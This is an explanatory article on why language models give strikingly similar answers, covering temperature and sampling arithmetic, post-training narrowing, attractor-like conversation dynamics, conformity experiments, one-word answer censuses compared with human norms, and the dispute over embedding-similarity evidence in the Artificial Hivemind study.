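# Why language models settle on the same answers, what it costs to move them off, and what their agreement is worth

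## What does it mean for language models to converge on an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. A chatbot writes its reply by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. The draw is usually random, so the same question can bring different answers. Yet even models from different companies often give the same one. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

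Researchers call this convergence. They also use the word when a conversation between models settles into a pattern, and when models change their answers after seeing what others said. The three have different causes and need different tests.

### Drawing a reply

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it writes "all" every time, and over a longer text the result is generic and repetitive. Random sampling instead draws each word according to its probability. A real vocabulary has many odd words, and although each is improbable, together they come up often enough to spoil sentences.

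Temperature is the dial between the two. The network first gives each token a raw score *u*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling so that they sum to one. Temperature *T* divides every score before that step. Because exp(*u*/*T*) is the same as exp(*u*) raised to the power 1/*T*, the effect on the probability of an answer *a* is

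p_T(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/T)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". At *T* = 1 nothing changes. In the textbook example, *T* = 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, *T* = 0.1 lifts it to 0.95, and *T* = 10 leaves the four words nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27.

The formula is exact for answers one token long. For longer replies, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature token by token differs from raising the probability of the whole reply to a power. Suppose a model asked for a tree gives "red oak" with probability 0.3, "red maple" with 0.3 and "willow" with 0.4, and each word is one token. Squaring the probabilities of the whole replies, which is what *T* = 0.5 ought to mean, raises "willow" to 0.47. Squaring token by token lowers it to 0.31, because the first token is "red" with probability 0.6 and "willow" with 0.4, and squaring favors the more probable token.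 So a low temperature can make a model less likely to give its single most probable reply.

Users can't always change the temperature, either. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Parikh re-ran all the questions at a requested temperature of 0, and 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, gave the same spread of answers as before. Agreement figures for those models describe them at whatever setting the provider chose.

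### How often two models match without contact

Take a question with three acceptable answers and a model that gives A with probability 0.60, B with 0.25 and C with 0.15. A is its modal answer, the one it gives most often over repeated runs. (A group of models has a modal answer too, once one pools their replies.) The usual measure of how widely the answers spread is entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

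which comes to 1.35 bits here. It would be 0 if the model always gave A, and 1.58 if all three answers were equally likely.

Now run a second model with the same three probabilities on another machine. Both give A with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, both give B with probability 0.0625, and both give C with probability 0.0225. The total is 0.445. The two models match almost half the time without exchanging a word, as often as if each had drawn from about 2.2 equally likely answers. In general the matching probability is Σ p(a)², and it climbs quickly as the distribution sharpens:

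| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.52 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.445 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.677 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.936 |

A mild preference for A would hardly show in a handful of runs at *T* = 2, but at *T* = 0.25 nearly every run gives A, even though the order of the answers is the same.

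All this assumes that the two models lean the same way. If they don't, the matching probability is Σ p(a)q(a), with *q* for the second model. Suppose the second model puts 0.25 on A, 0.60 on B and 0.15 on C. The two models then match with probability 0.32 at *T* = 1, but only 0.06 when both are sharpened to *T* = 0.25. Mode collapse, in which a trained model loses variety and puts most of its probability on a few outputs, therefore doesn't fully explain agreement between models. Two collapsed models can disagree nearly every time. To agree often, they must have collapsed onto the same answer, which needs its own explanation.

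### Base models and post-training

Temperature can sharpen a distribution when the model runs, and training can sharpen it by changing the model itself. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web, so it can continue a document but isn't much of an assistant. Developers turn it into one by post-training. The Allen Institute for AI has published every step for one family of models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. The base model is trained on about six trillion tokens. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it still learns to predict the next token, but on example prompts with good replies. The next step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it on pairs of replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The last step is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes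 its own replies. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, a fixed rule checks these replies, instead of the learned model of human preferences used in earlier systems. Some developers vary these steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one open model, Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran RL before DPO, and a version of OLMo 3 that skips SFT.

Parikh sampled the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 at both ends of this sequence. The average entropy of its answers to one-word questions fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.09 bits after the last stage. Some of that drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, so its real choices narrowed by less than the drop suggests.

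### Three things that go by one name

In Parikh's study, each model answered each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation and without seeing any other answers, including its own earlier ones. Any agreement therefore came from the models' own probabilities. A shared answer is one that is the most common answer for many separately run models, and the arithmetic above is enough to produce one.

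A second kind of convergence requires a model's output to become part of its next input. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, their replies drifted toward a characteristic style and content, which differed from model to model. A conversation can therefore settle firmly even when different models agree on nothing, so settling isn't good evidence of a shared answer. Repeated paraphrasing also settles into a pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that a model paraphrasing its own paraphrases ends up alternating between two versions.

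Models can also converge through conformity, when a model sees other answers and moves toward them. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed this in humans in 1951, when people went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of the trials where the group was plainly wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts his design by telling a model, before it answers a multiple-choice question, that seven earlier participants all chose the same wrong letter. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) has each model answer alone before telling it that several peers agree on a different answer. This extra step is important for distinguishing conformity from other kinds of convergence. The models that gave up their first answer mostly switched to the group's answer instead of spreading across the other options, so the group's answer itself influenced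 them.

Conformity is easy to confuse with a shared preference unless we know what each model answers alone. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found some conformity in every frontier model it tested, but the effect was strong when the group's answer was close to what the model would have produced anyway and negligible when it was far off. So if three models in a discussion all end on "oak", some of them may have switched to it, and "oak" may already have been among the most likely answers for those that did. Running each model separately, without showing it the discussion, would test how much of the agreement remains.

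### What an attractor is

Much of this literature borrows the word "attractor" from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies the effects of applying the same rule repeatedly. The rule is a function *f* that turns each state into the next. A fixed point is a state *p* that the rule doesn't change, so *f*(*p*) = *p*, and a cycle is a set of states that repeat in the same order forever.

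The function f(x) = x² has two fixed points, 0 and 1. Applying it repeatedly from 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and so on toward 0, while starting from 1.01 gives values that grow without limit. So 0 attracts nearby points and 1 repels them, although a sequence that starts at exactly 1 stays there. The basin of attraction of 0 is the set of all starting points that lead to it, here everything between −1 and 1. For f(x) = x² − 1, the attractor is a cycle, and a sequence that starts at 0.5 soon alternates between values close to 0 and values close to −1.

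Mathematicians have never quite agreed on the definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared the definitions then in use and proposed one that depends only on where starting points end up. Under his definition, a closed set is an attractor if a randomly chosen starting point has a positive chance of being drawn to it, and if no smaller closed set would draw in essentially the same starting points. Most other authors also require some stability, meaning that a state that starts close to the attractor stays close. Milnor deliberately left this out. He gave the example of a rule on a circle under which every starting point ends at the same point, but one that starts just past it has to travel all the way round to get back. Stable attractors are more useful for describing language models, since the practical question is usually whether a model returns after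 a prompt or another speaker has pushed it a little way off.

All of these definitions require a rule that takes the last state as its input. Putting a question to 105 models in fresh conversations involves no such rule, because no answer depends on the one before it. A loaded die that shows six on 60% of throws is just as likely to show six after a two as after any other throw, so it isn't being drawn back to six. A model that usually names an oak may be like this die. To find out, one would introduce another tree into the conversation, let the exchange run for several turns, and check whether the model returns to the oak, then repeat the test with many other trees.

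Ko and Geiping are careful to call their end regions "attractor-like", by analogy. They repeated some debates with three random seeds and got comparable endpoints, which shows that the endpoint is reproducible from a given opening, but not that a debate would return to it after being pushed away. Wang and colleagues came closer to showing such a return with the paraphrase cycle, where the alternation persisted after they switched prompts and even models partway through the loop.

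### Running apart and being independent

Two models run separately when neither is given any of the other's output. They are statistically independent when one's answer gives no information about the other's, so the probability that both answer A is the product of their individual probabilities of answering A. Models that run separately can easily fail to be statistically independent.

The calculation of 0.445 could multiply the separate probabilities because it took both distributions as known. An observer who meets a new question doesn't know them. Suppose that on every question the training text favours one of two answers, A or B, that the observer has no idea which, and that each model gives the favoured answer 90% of the time. To the observer, each model is equally likely to say A or B, so if their answers were independent, they would match on half of the questions. The actual rate is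 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Once the first model has said A, the chance that the second will say A rises from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the models exchange no messages, because both learned from text that favours the same answer.

Real models share a lot of this kind of background. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual training data as text scraped from the web, often from the snapshots that the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes. Ettinger and colleagues built a new collection for Olmo 3, but they describe it as drawing on largely the same types of sources as other open projects. Sources of the same type can contain different documents, and many developers don't publish a list of theirs, so the size of the overlap mostly has to be inferred. The overlap in training methods is easier to see. The open models in *Represented but misread* come from several developers, and nearly all of those whose training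 stages are published go through some combination of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". The evidence comes from questions like "Name a tree", where no tree is wrong. When a question has a right answer, models can also agree because they have all learned it, as when they name Paris as the capital of France. But they can also share a mistake, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, so their agreement alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

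## How often do separately run models give the same short answer?

Parikh designed the One-Word Census so that scoring it takes little more than counting. Each of its 96 prompts includes an instruction to reply with one word only. One prompt is "Pick a word", and the others each name a category, as in "Name a tree", "Name a cheese" or "Name a philosopher". Parikh ran each prompt eight times on each of 105 models, mostly in September and October 2026, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer normally puts ahead of the user's message). The models came from more than twenty labs and included old and new assistants from the major companies, small open models, and models that volunteers had retrained to take on a persona. Together they gave 78,348 usable answers.

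A script cleaned the replies before comparing them. It ignored capitals and punctuation and kept only the last word, so "A common color is blue." counted as "blue". It also merged plurals with singulars and spelling variants with each other. Two answers then either matched or didn't, with no partial credit. Parikh chose this simple comparison because of a pilot with free-form answers, which a program compared by meaning. In that pilot, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 came out as the most unusual model, but the difference lay in its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, ERNIE was more conventional than most of the panel.

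### Scoring one model against the rest

To measure how unusual a single model is, Parikh uses answer-choice surprisal. For each answer the model gives, one counts how often all the other models gave it and converts that share into bits:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (n(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

*n*(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of answers they gave to that prompt, and *V* is the number of different answers across all models, including the one being scored. *n*(*a*) and *N* exclude the scored model's own answers so that repeating an answer doesn't make it count as more common. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

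Suppose the other models gave 28 answers, of which 15 were "oak", 7 "maple" and 6 "pine", and the model being scored answered "oak", "oak", "maple" and "baobab". There are four different answers, so the denominator is 28 + 4 = 32. Each "oak" scores −log₂((15 + 1)/32) = 1 bit, "maple" scores −log₂((7 + 1)/32) = 2 bits, and "baobab" scores −log₂((0 + 1)/32) = 5 bits, for an average of 2.25 bits. A model's overall score is this average over all its answers to all the prompts, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as likely among the other models. The actual scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

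### How concentrated the answers are

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the models' answers. "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers for deserts, "quartz" 98% for minerals, "oak" 95% for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "Toyota" 94% for car brands. In these categories, most of the remaining answers were a single runner-up. Answers varied much more in other categories. The most common virtue, "honesty", made up only 23% of answers, and no reptile made up more than 27%. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%.

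These shares set limits on how often two models match. As before, the probability of a match is the sum of the squared shares. For two trees drawn at random from the pool, it is at least 0.95², or 0.90. For a category where the modal answer takes 58%, it is at least 0.34 and at most 0.51, which it would reach if every other answer were the same word. So in a typical category, two models give the same word roughly a third to a half of the time.

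The models agreed less often when asked to "Pick a word." Their 816 answers included 122 different words, with "serendipity" given 372 times and "apple", the next most common, 44 times. Two answers drawn at random from this pool match a little more than 20% of the time. If the models drew evenly from only the thousand most common English words, two answers would match 0.1% of the time.

The most common answers also seem stable, at least over a few months. Parikh gave 31 of the prompts to an earlier panel in July and repeated them in the autumn on 41 of the same models. The most common answer changed in two categories, from "sapphire" to "diamond" among gemstones and from "ant" to "butterfly" among insects. Overall, the July and autumn answers differed about as much as two random halves of the same runs differ from each other.

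### Checking the format and the panel

Asking for one word might push models toward the most famous example, so Parikh sent the whole panel the category prompts again without the length instruction and counted the first answer each reply settled on. "Oak" made up 95% of replies without the instruction and 94% with it, and "apple" made up 84% and 83%. "Rose" fell from 93% to 85% when the instruction was removed. The instruction mattered more for people's names. When asked for a painter in one word, the models named Picasso 59% of the time, but without the instruction their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

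Individual models' scores were less consistent. When models were ranked by how unusual their replies were, the ranking from free replies correlated at only 0.58 with the ranking from one-word replies. The census is therefore better evidence of what models say as a group than of which model is most conventional.

Weak models don't seem to inflate the agreement by falling back on obvious answers. The most common answer made up 64% of answers on average among the 87 models from established labs, and 56% among the 18 small, persona-tuned and search-based models. For "Pick a word", "serendipity" made up 49% of the established labs' answers and 28% of the others'. Both groups had the same favorite in 82 of the 96 categories, so the 18 models mostly added rare answers. Leaving out the cheaper, faster versions of the major labs' models as well made almost no difference.

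### What people say when asked for a tree

"Name a tree" is arguably a request for a typical tree, and people have typical trees in mind too, so a share of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say "oak". Psychologists have collected such figures for decades because they need to know which members of a category come to mind first. Parikh used a set that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004. American students had listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh took the first item on each student's list.

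Twenty categories appear in both studies. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Among the students, 31% named "oak" as their first tree. The models almost never gave some of the students' common answers. For example, 14% of the students named "orange" as their first fruit, but it was only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

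Pooling all the runs counts each model eight times and each student once. Parikh corrected for this by giving each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories where the full spread of human answers is available. The most common answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The models' answers were as varied as an even split among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for the students. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had also given.

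The comparison is imperfect because the students were writing the start of a list, while the models were asked for only one word. The students were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and their other answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. This was one of two categories where people agreed more than models did. The other was occupations, where the difference was small, with "doctor" at 33% for people and 32% for models.

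Small changes in wording also matter. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh used the student study's phrase, "a precious stone". A swing this large is a good reason not to treat the figure for any one category as a fixed fact about models. For the six categories where the two studies had used different phrases, Parikh compared the students with a rerun that used the student study's wording but covered only the 44 models of an earlier panel. The average over 20 categories is more reliable, although the set leans toward categories with an obvious typical member. Many such problems would have to skew the results in the same direction to produce a difference of 33 percentage points.

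### Creativity tests

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people recruited online the same three standard tests of creativity. The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an everyday object, here a book, a fork, a table, a hammer or a pair of pants. Forward Flow starts from a word such as "candle" and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for up to 20 words. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

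Each answer is a list, so exact matching would miss most of the resemblance between two answers. Wenger and Kenett compared embeddings instead. An embedding is a vector, or long list of numbers, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. For the main comparison, the researchers kept only seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't exaggerate the result.

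| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored about as well as people on originality, but the repetition between them appears only when lists from several models are compared.

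Some of the difference comes from the form of the answers. An early version of the prompt for the Alternative Uses Test drew longer phrases from models than from people, and similar phrasing can make different ideas look alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt and also ran a stricter comparison that kept only one-word uses. In that comparison, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14, so the figures in the table probably overstate how much more alike the models' ideas are, but a clear difference remains.

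The researchers also tried to make the models more varied by telling them to be as novel and bold as possible and promising $200 for the highest score. The distance on the Alternative Uses Test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Even an instruction to be bland and soulless raised the distance to 0.492, so part of the improvement may come from changing the prompt, whatever the change. Mixing models from different companies didn't help much. Five models from Meta's Llama family were 0.441 apart on average, and unrelated models 0.445, although five models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

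These models are all old now. In a follow-up, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), including Wenger, gave the same kind of test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models from different companies that came out at around the same time. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. Each model answered only once per object, so the results are more informative about the trend than about any one model, but they give no sign that newer models' answers differ more from one another.

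### Advice and recommendations

Repeated answers matter more when users ask for advice. Cody Collier put everyday requests for advice to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports the main results. When asked for a book that would change the user's life, the models gave *Man's Search for Meaning*, Viktor Frankl's account of surviving the Nazi concentration camps, 73% of the time. When asked what to study, they gave computer science 90% of the time. For a person with $10,000 to invest, 98% of the answers that named something recommended an index fund, which holds a whole market instead of a few chosen companies.

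The last figure excludes replies that named no investment, so if there were any, the share of all replies must be lower. Collier's models also had no system prompt and no memory of the user. A real student would usually mention some grades or interests, and a chatbot with memory may already have such details. Collier's figures therefore describe answers given without specific details about the user, and Neely adds that such details did shift the answers. Someone else recounted the published data and found slightly different numbers with the same pattern. The recount supports Collier's arithmetic but doesn't test whether other questions would give the same result.

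Models agree much less on some recommendations. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a small web tool that asks 12 models for their top three of anything, such as castles in Ireland, and tells each to give its own independent opinion. Each model gets full credit for an item that the other eleven rank in the same place and half credit for one they rank elsewhere, so perfect agreement would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for DeepSeek. They depend on which questions the tool's author happened to try and on another model's judgment of whether two names, such as "Rock of Cashel" and "Cashel Rock", refer to the same thing.

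Agreement can be lower still when the answer is a long list. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for 200 dates in world history, collecting about 300 lists. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared 18 events out of 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. Most events therefore differed between lists, but switching companies added little variety beyond what asking ChatGPT again would have given. A question that asks for a single item shows only a model's top preference, which may be where models are most alike.

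### A shared opinion about humans

Opinions are harder to count. For *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), ModelCompare asked 12 models three times each for their most controversial view of people. It judged that 29 of the 35 answers expressed the same view, that humans put belonging ahead of truth, and every model gave that answer at least once. After the company extended the test to 14 models, the count was 35 of 41, according to Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026).

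ModelCompare grouped the answers by hand, and did so generously. For example, it counted GPT-6 Astra's criticism of people for "making convenience look like principle" as the shared view, though that answer relates to self-deception and not obviously to belonging. A stricter grouping would give a lower total. The models also didn't always give the shared view. One of Claude Opus 5.5's three answers was that people are far more decent than they believe.

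The prompt also told the models not to hedge, and ModelCompare didn't try a neutral version, so the test can't distinguish what models tend to say about humans from what they tend to say when someone demands a controversial opinion. ModelCompare also didn't ask people the same question, so 35 of 41 is much weaker evidence of unusual agreement than the figures for trees and fruit, where the human answers are known.

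### When the same answer is a good one

How much this agreement matters depends on whether some answers are better than others, which is true of ways to invest $10,000 but not of a request to name a tree. Gupta (2026) writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that finance professors have tried for decades to get the public to hold diversified index funds instead of picking stocks. If nearly all models recommend index funds, they are repeating standard expert advice, and scattered answers would be more worrying. People seem to act on that advice. Gupta describes a study by Valerie Baldinger, a doctoral student, that links investors' conversations with chatbots to their trades and finds that the conversations move them toward index funds. Wenger similarly told Kayser-Bril that we expect models to resemble each other in their use of language and their grasp of facts.

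Computer science is harder to judge. It may be a sensible suggestion when the model knows nothing about the student, but the right degree depends on the student and on how many others are training for the same jobs. Computer science is unlikely to be the best choice for 90% of the people who ask.

Even a good name is less useful if other projects share it. For *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave 19 models ten briefs for naming things such as a game or a software product, for 505 runs in all. Several models agreed on certain names, including "Ledgerly". The number of projects called Ledgerly on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, has grown from 10 to 803. That count doesn't show how many of the names came from a model. But Schipper had become curious about shared names after naming a word game Glyphfall in February and then finding other games with the same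 name. Schipper asked two of their developers, and both said that an AI had come up with it.

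## Are longer answers also alike, or do the measurements exaggerate it?

It's easy to see that two models agree when both say "oak", but longer answers almost never match word for word. Researchers therefore have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as agreement, and what baseline to compare that similarity with. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models write strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In September 2026, another group used some of the same data to argue that the study hadn't established this, though the two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest.

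### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 prompts, from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept short English requests and had GPT-4o pick out those with many possible good answers. More than half of the prompts ask for creative writing, and 15% ask for ideas. The researchers then gave 100 of the prompts to more than 70 models, 50 times each, at temperature 1 and with top-p sampling, which here draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

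The researchers computed an embedding of each answer and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. The distances in the creativity tests were 1 minus this cosine. When one model had written all 50 answers, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For two different models, it was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

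The best-known example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five models answered it 50 times each, and the researchers plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the embeddings varied most. The plot showed a large group of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

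Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments of the models' answers, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better, so these prompts seem to have many good answers. Automatic raters, including the reward models that developers use to score replies during training, correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop occurs because correlations weaken when the range of quality shrinks. The ratings also don't measure how varied human answers would be, because the participants only judged what models had written.

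### What a similarity of 0.8 means

A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, because the score depends on the network that computes the embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took random pairs of Reddit comments and got an average cosine of 0.92 with one network, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with a third. The score can also depend on length. When they kept the first 150 words of the same 20,000 comments instead of the first 10, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with the first network and from 0.45 to 0.61 with the second, although the writers and topics were the same. The average barely changed with the third network.

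This can make a trend appear where none exists. Liu had reported that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after late 2022, while liberal users changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of that difference remained. They think the risk is mainly in studies that follow texts over time or compare texts of unequal length, using networks that place nearly all texts close together.

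Jiang and colleagues' network doesn't have this crowding problem, since answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. The original paper used those answers as its baseline, which makes 0.8 look very high. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the baseline calculation and got a median of about 0.11, with only 0.05% of pairs above 0.8. But a pair in this baseline might compare a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two writers answering the same prompt will score higher than that if they stay on topic.

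Such a reference level is called a null, meaning the similarity to expect if the effect being tested were absent. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one for answers that share a prompt but have different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They built it in two ways from the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang's group had shared. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in each of 100 answers per prompt, so the embeddings played no part in deciding which ideas were different. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second.

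| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a model | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs from one model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |

So a pair can pass the 0.8 threshold even if one answer is about a river and the other is about a thief. Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 seems to come from both answers responding to the same question in the same language at about the same length. Still, the original pairs pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The original pairs' 61% comes from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high.

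A rough calculation suggests that substantial repetition remains even under the stricter null. Suppose that every pair with the same idea scores above 0.8, and that 20% of pairs with different ideas do too. For 61% of all pairs to score above 0.8, about half must share an idea, because 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.49 ≈ 0.61. If 32% of pairs with different ideas score that high, the share that must have the same idea falls to 43%. The share would be higher if some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, and lower if one model's different ideas resemble each other more than different ideas from the mixed pool of 43 models do.

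The stricter null may also be too strict. It consists of text by models, so if all models write about a topic in the same style, that shared style raises the null and the comparison doesn't detect it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style hardly matters when the topics differ. Answers to different prompts score 0.111 when they come from one model and 0.109 when they come from different models. They acknowledge that style could still matter when the topic is the same, and that only human answers would show how much.

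Jiang and colleagues also counted how many models wrote the 50 most similar answers to a prompt. The average was about 8 of 25. If each model's answers formed a tight group of their own, the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the model's identity made no difference to the answer. The observed 8 is closer to the figure for models that are easy to tell apart, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 varied human writers.

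### One river and a long tail

The critics also doubted the map of time metaphors. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times each. In their data, a map of the first two directions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the embeddings. Clustering programs that used more of the embedding found between 4 and 52 groups per topic. On the original answers about time, three programs found 42, 5 and 4. None of the programs found just two groups, but their counts vary too much to be good evidence of the true number of ideas.

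Reading the answers is a more direct test. Claude Fable 5 noted what each of the critics' 750 responses compared time to, and 80.5% mentioned a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, while candles, glaciers, tides and other comparisons were less common. Of 2,150 responses from the original study, written by 43 open models, 90.2% mentioned a river. The next most common comparison, a thief, appeared in 4.5%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%.

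Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the two-cluster description but accept that the answers are concentrated. For someone who just wants a metaphor, their correction if anything makes the original result look worse. Two responses drawn at random from the original data would both mention a river about 81% of the time (0.902²), not far below the 90% or more for two trees in the one-word study.

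The tail matters to the critics because it means that other metaphors already appear under the plain prompt, so a better prompt might bring them out more often. But much of the tail in their own data comes from 132 responses that each offered several metaphors, mostly from 5 of the 15 models. These responses also explain why the shares add up to more than 100%. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1%, and 26 of the 37 comparisons disappear. So the models mentioned most of the rarer metaphors only as one option among several.

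Time was also an unrepresentative example, because it had the most similar answers within each model of any of the 12 topics. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the responses that Claude Fable 5 could classify. That is a lot for a prompt with so many possible answers, but far below 90%.

### What the revised paper changed

Jiang and colleagues revised several of the disputed statements in their paper in October 2026. In the caption under the map of time metaphors, they had written that the responses "form just two primary clusters". They now describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The new caption is accurate, but the main text still mentions two primary visual clusters. They also say in the revision that the similarity of unrelated answers is only a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

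The third change is that the revised paper calls training one part of a broader remedy, alongside methods applied when the model runs. The original paper had found that min-p left most of the repetition in place, and it concluded that developers needed to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about others, especially since people who rated min-p's output in its inventors' own tests didn't find it more varied. They also tried rewording the prompt, which raised measured variety.

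These changes address the criticism of the wording. The harder criticism is that "homogeneous" means little without knowing how much people's answers vary, and the revised analysis still includes no human answers to the same prompts. It also keeps the count of 8 models without giving an expected count for comparison.

### How similar are human answers?

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, makes the missing comparison with human answers. It took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages that volunteers wrote. Most of the prompts had about three answers from different people. The study had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times and measured similarity with the same embedding network that Jiang and colleagues used.

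Two answers from the same model had an average similarity score of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two from different models and 0.657 for two from different people. Of the 253 model pairs, 245 scored above the human average. The other eight all involved one of two very small models whose answers in languages other than English often broke down into nonsense.

The human figure supports part of the critics' case. People answering the same prompt score 0.657, so if unrelated answers score about 0.11, the shared prompt accounts for roughly 85% of the rise from there to the models' 0.750. This estimate is rough because the 0.11 comes from a different set of prompts, all in English. Still, it suggests that the extra similarity between models is real but much smaller than it appears when their answers are compared with unrelated ones.

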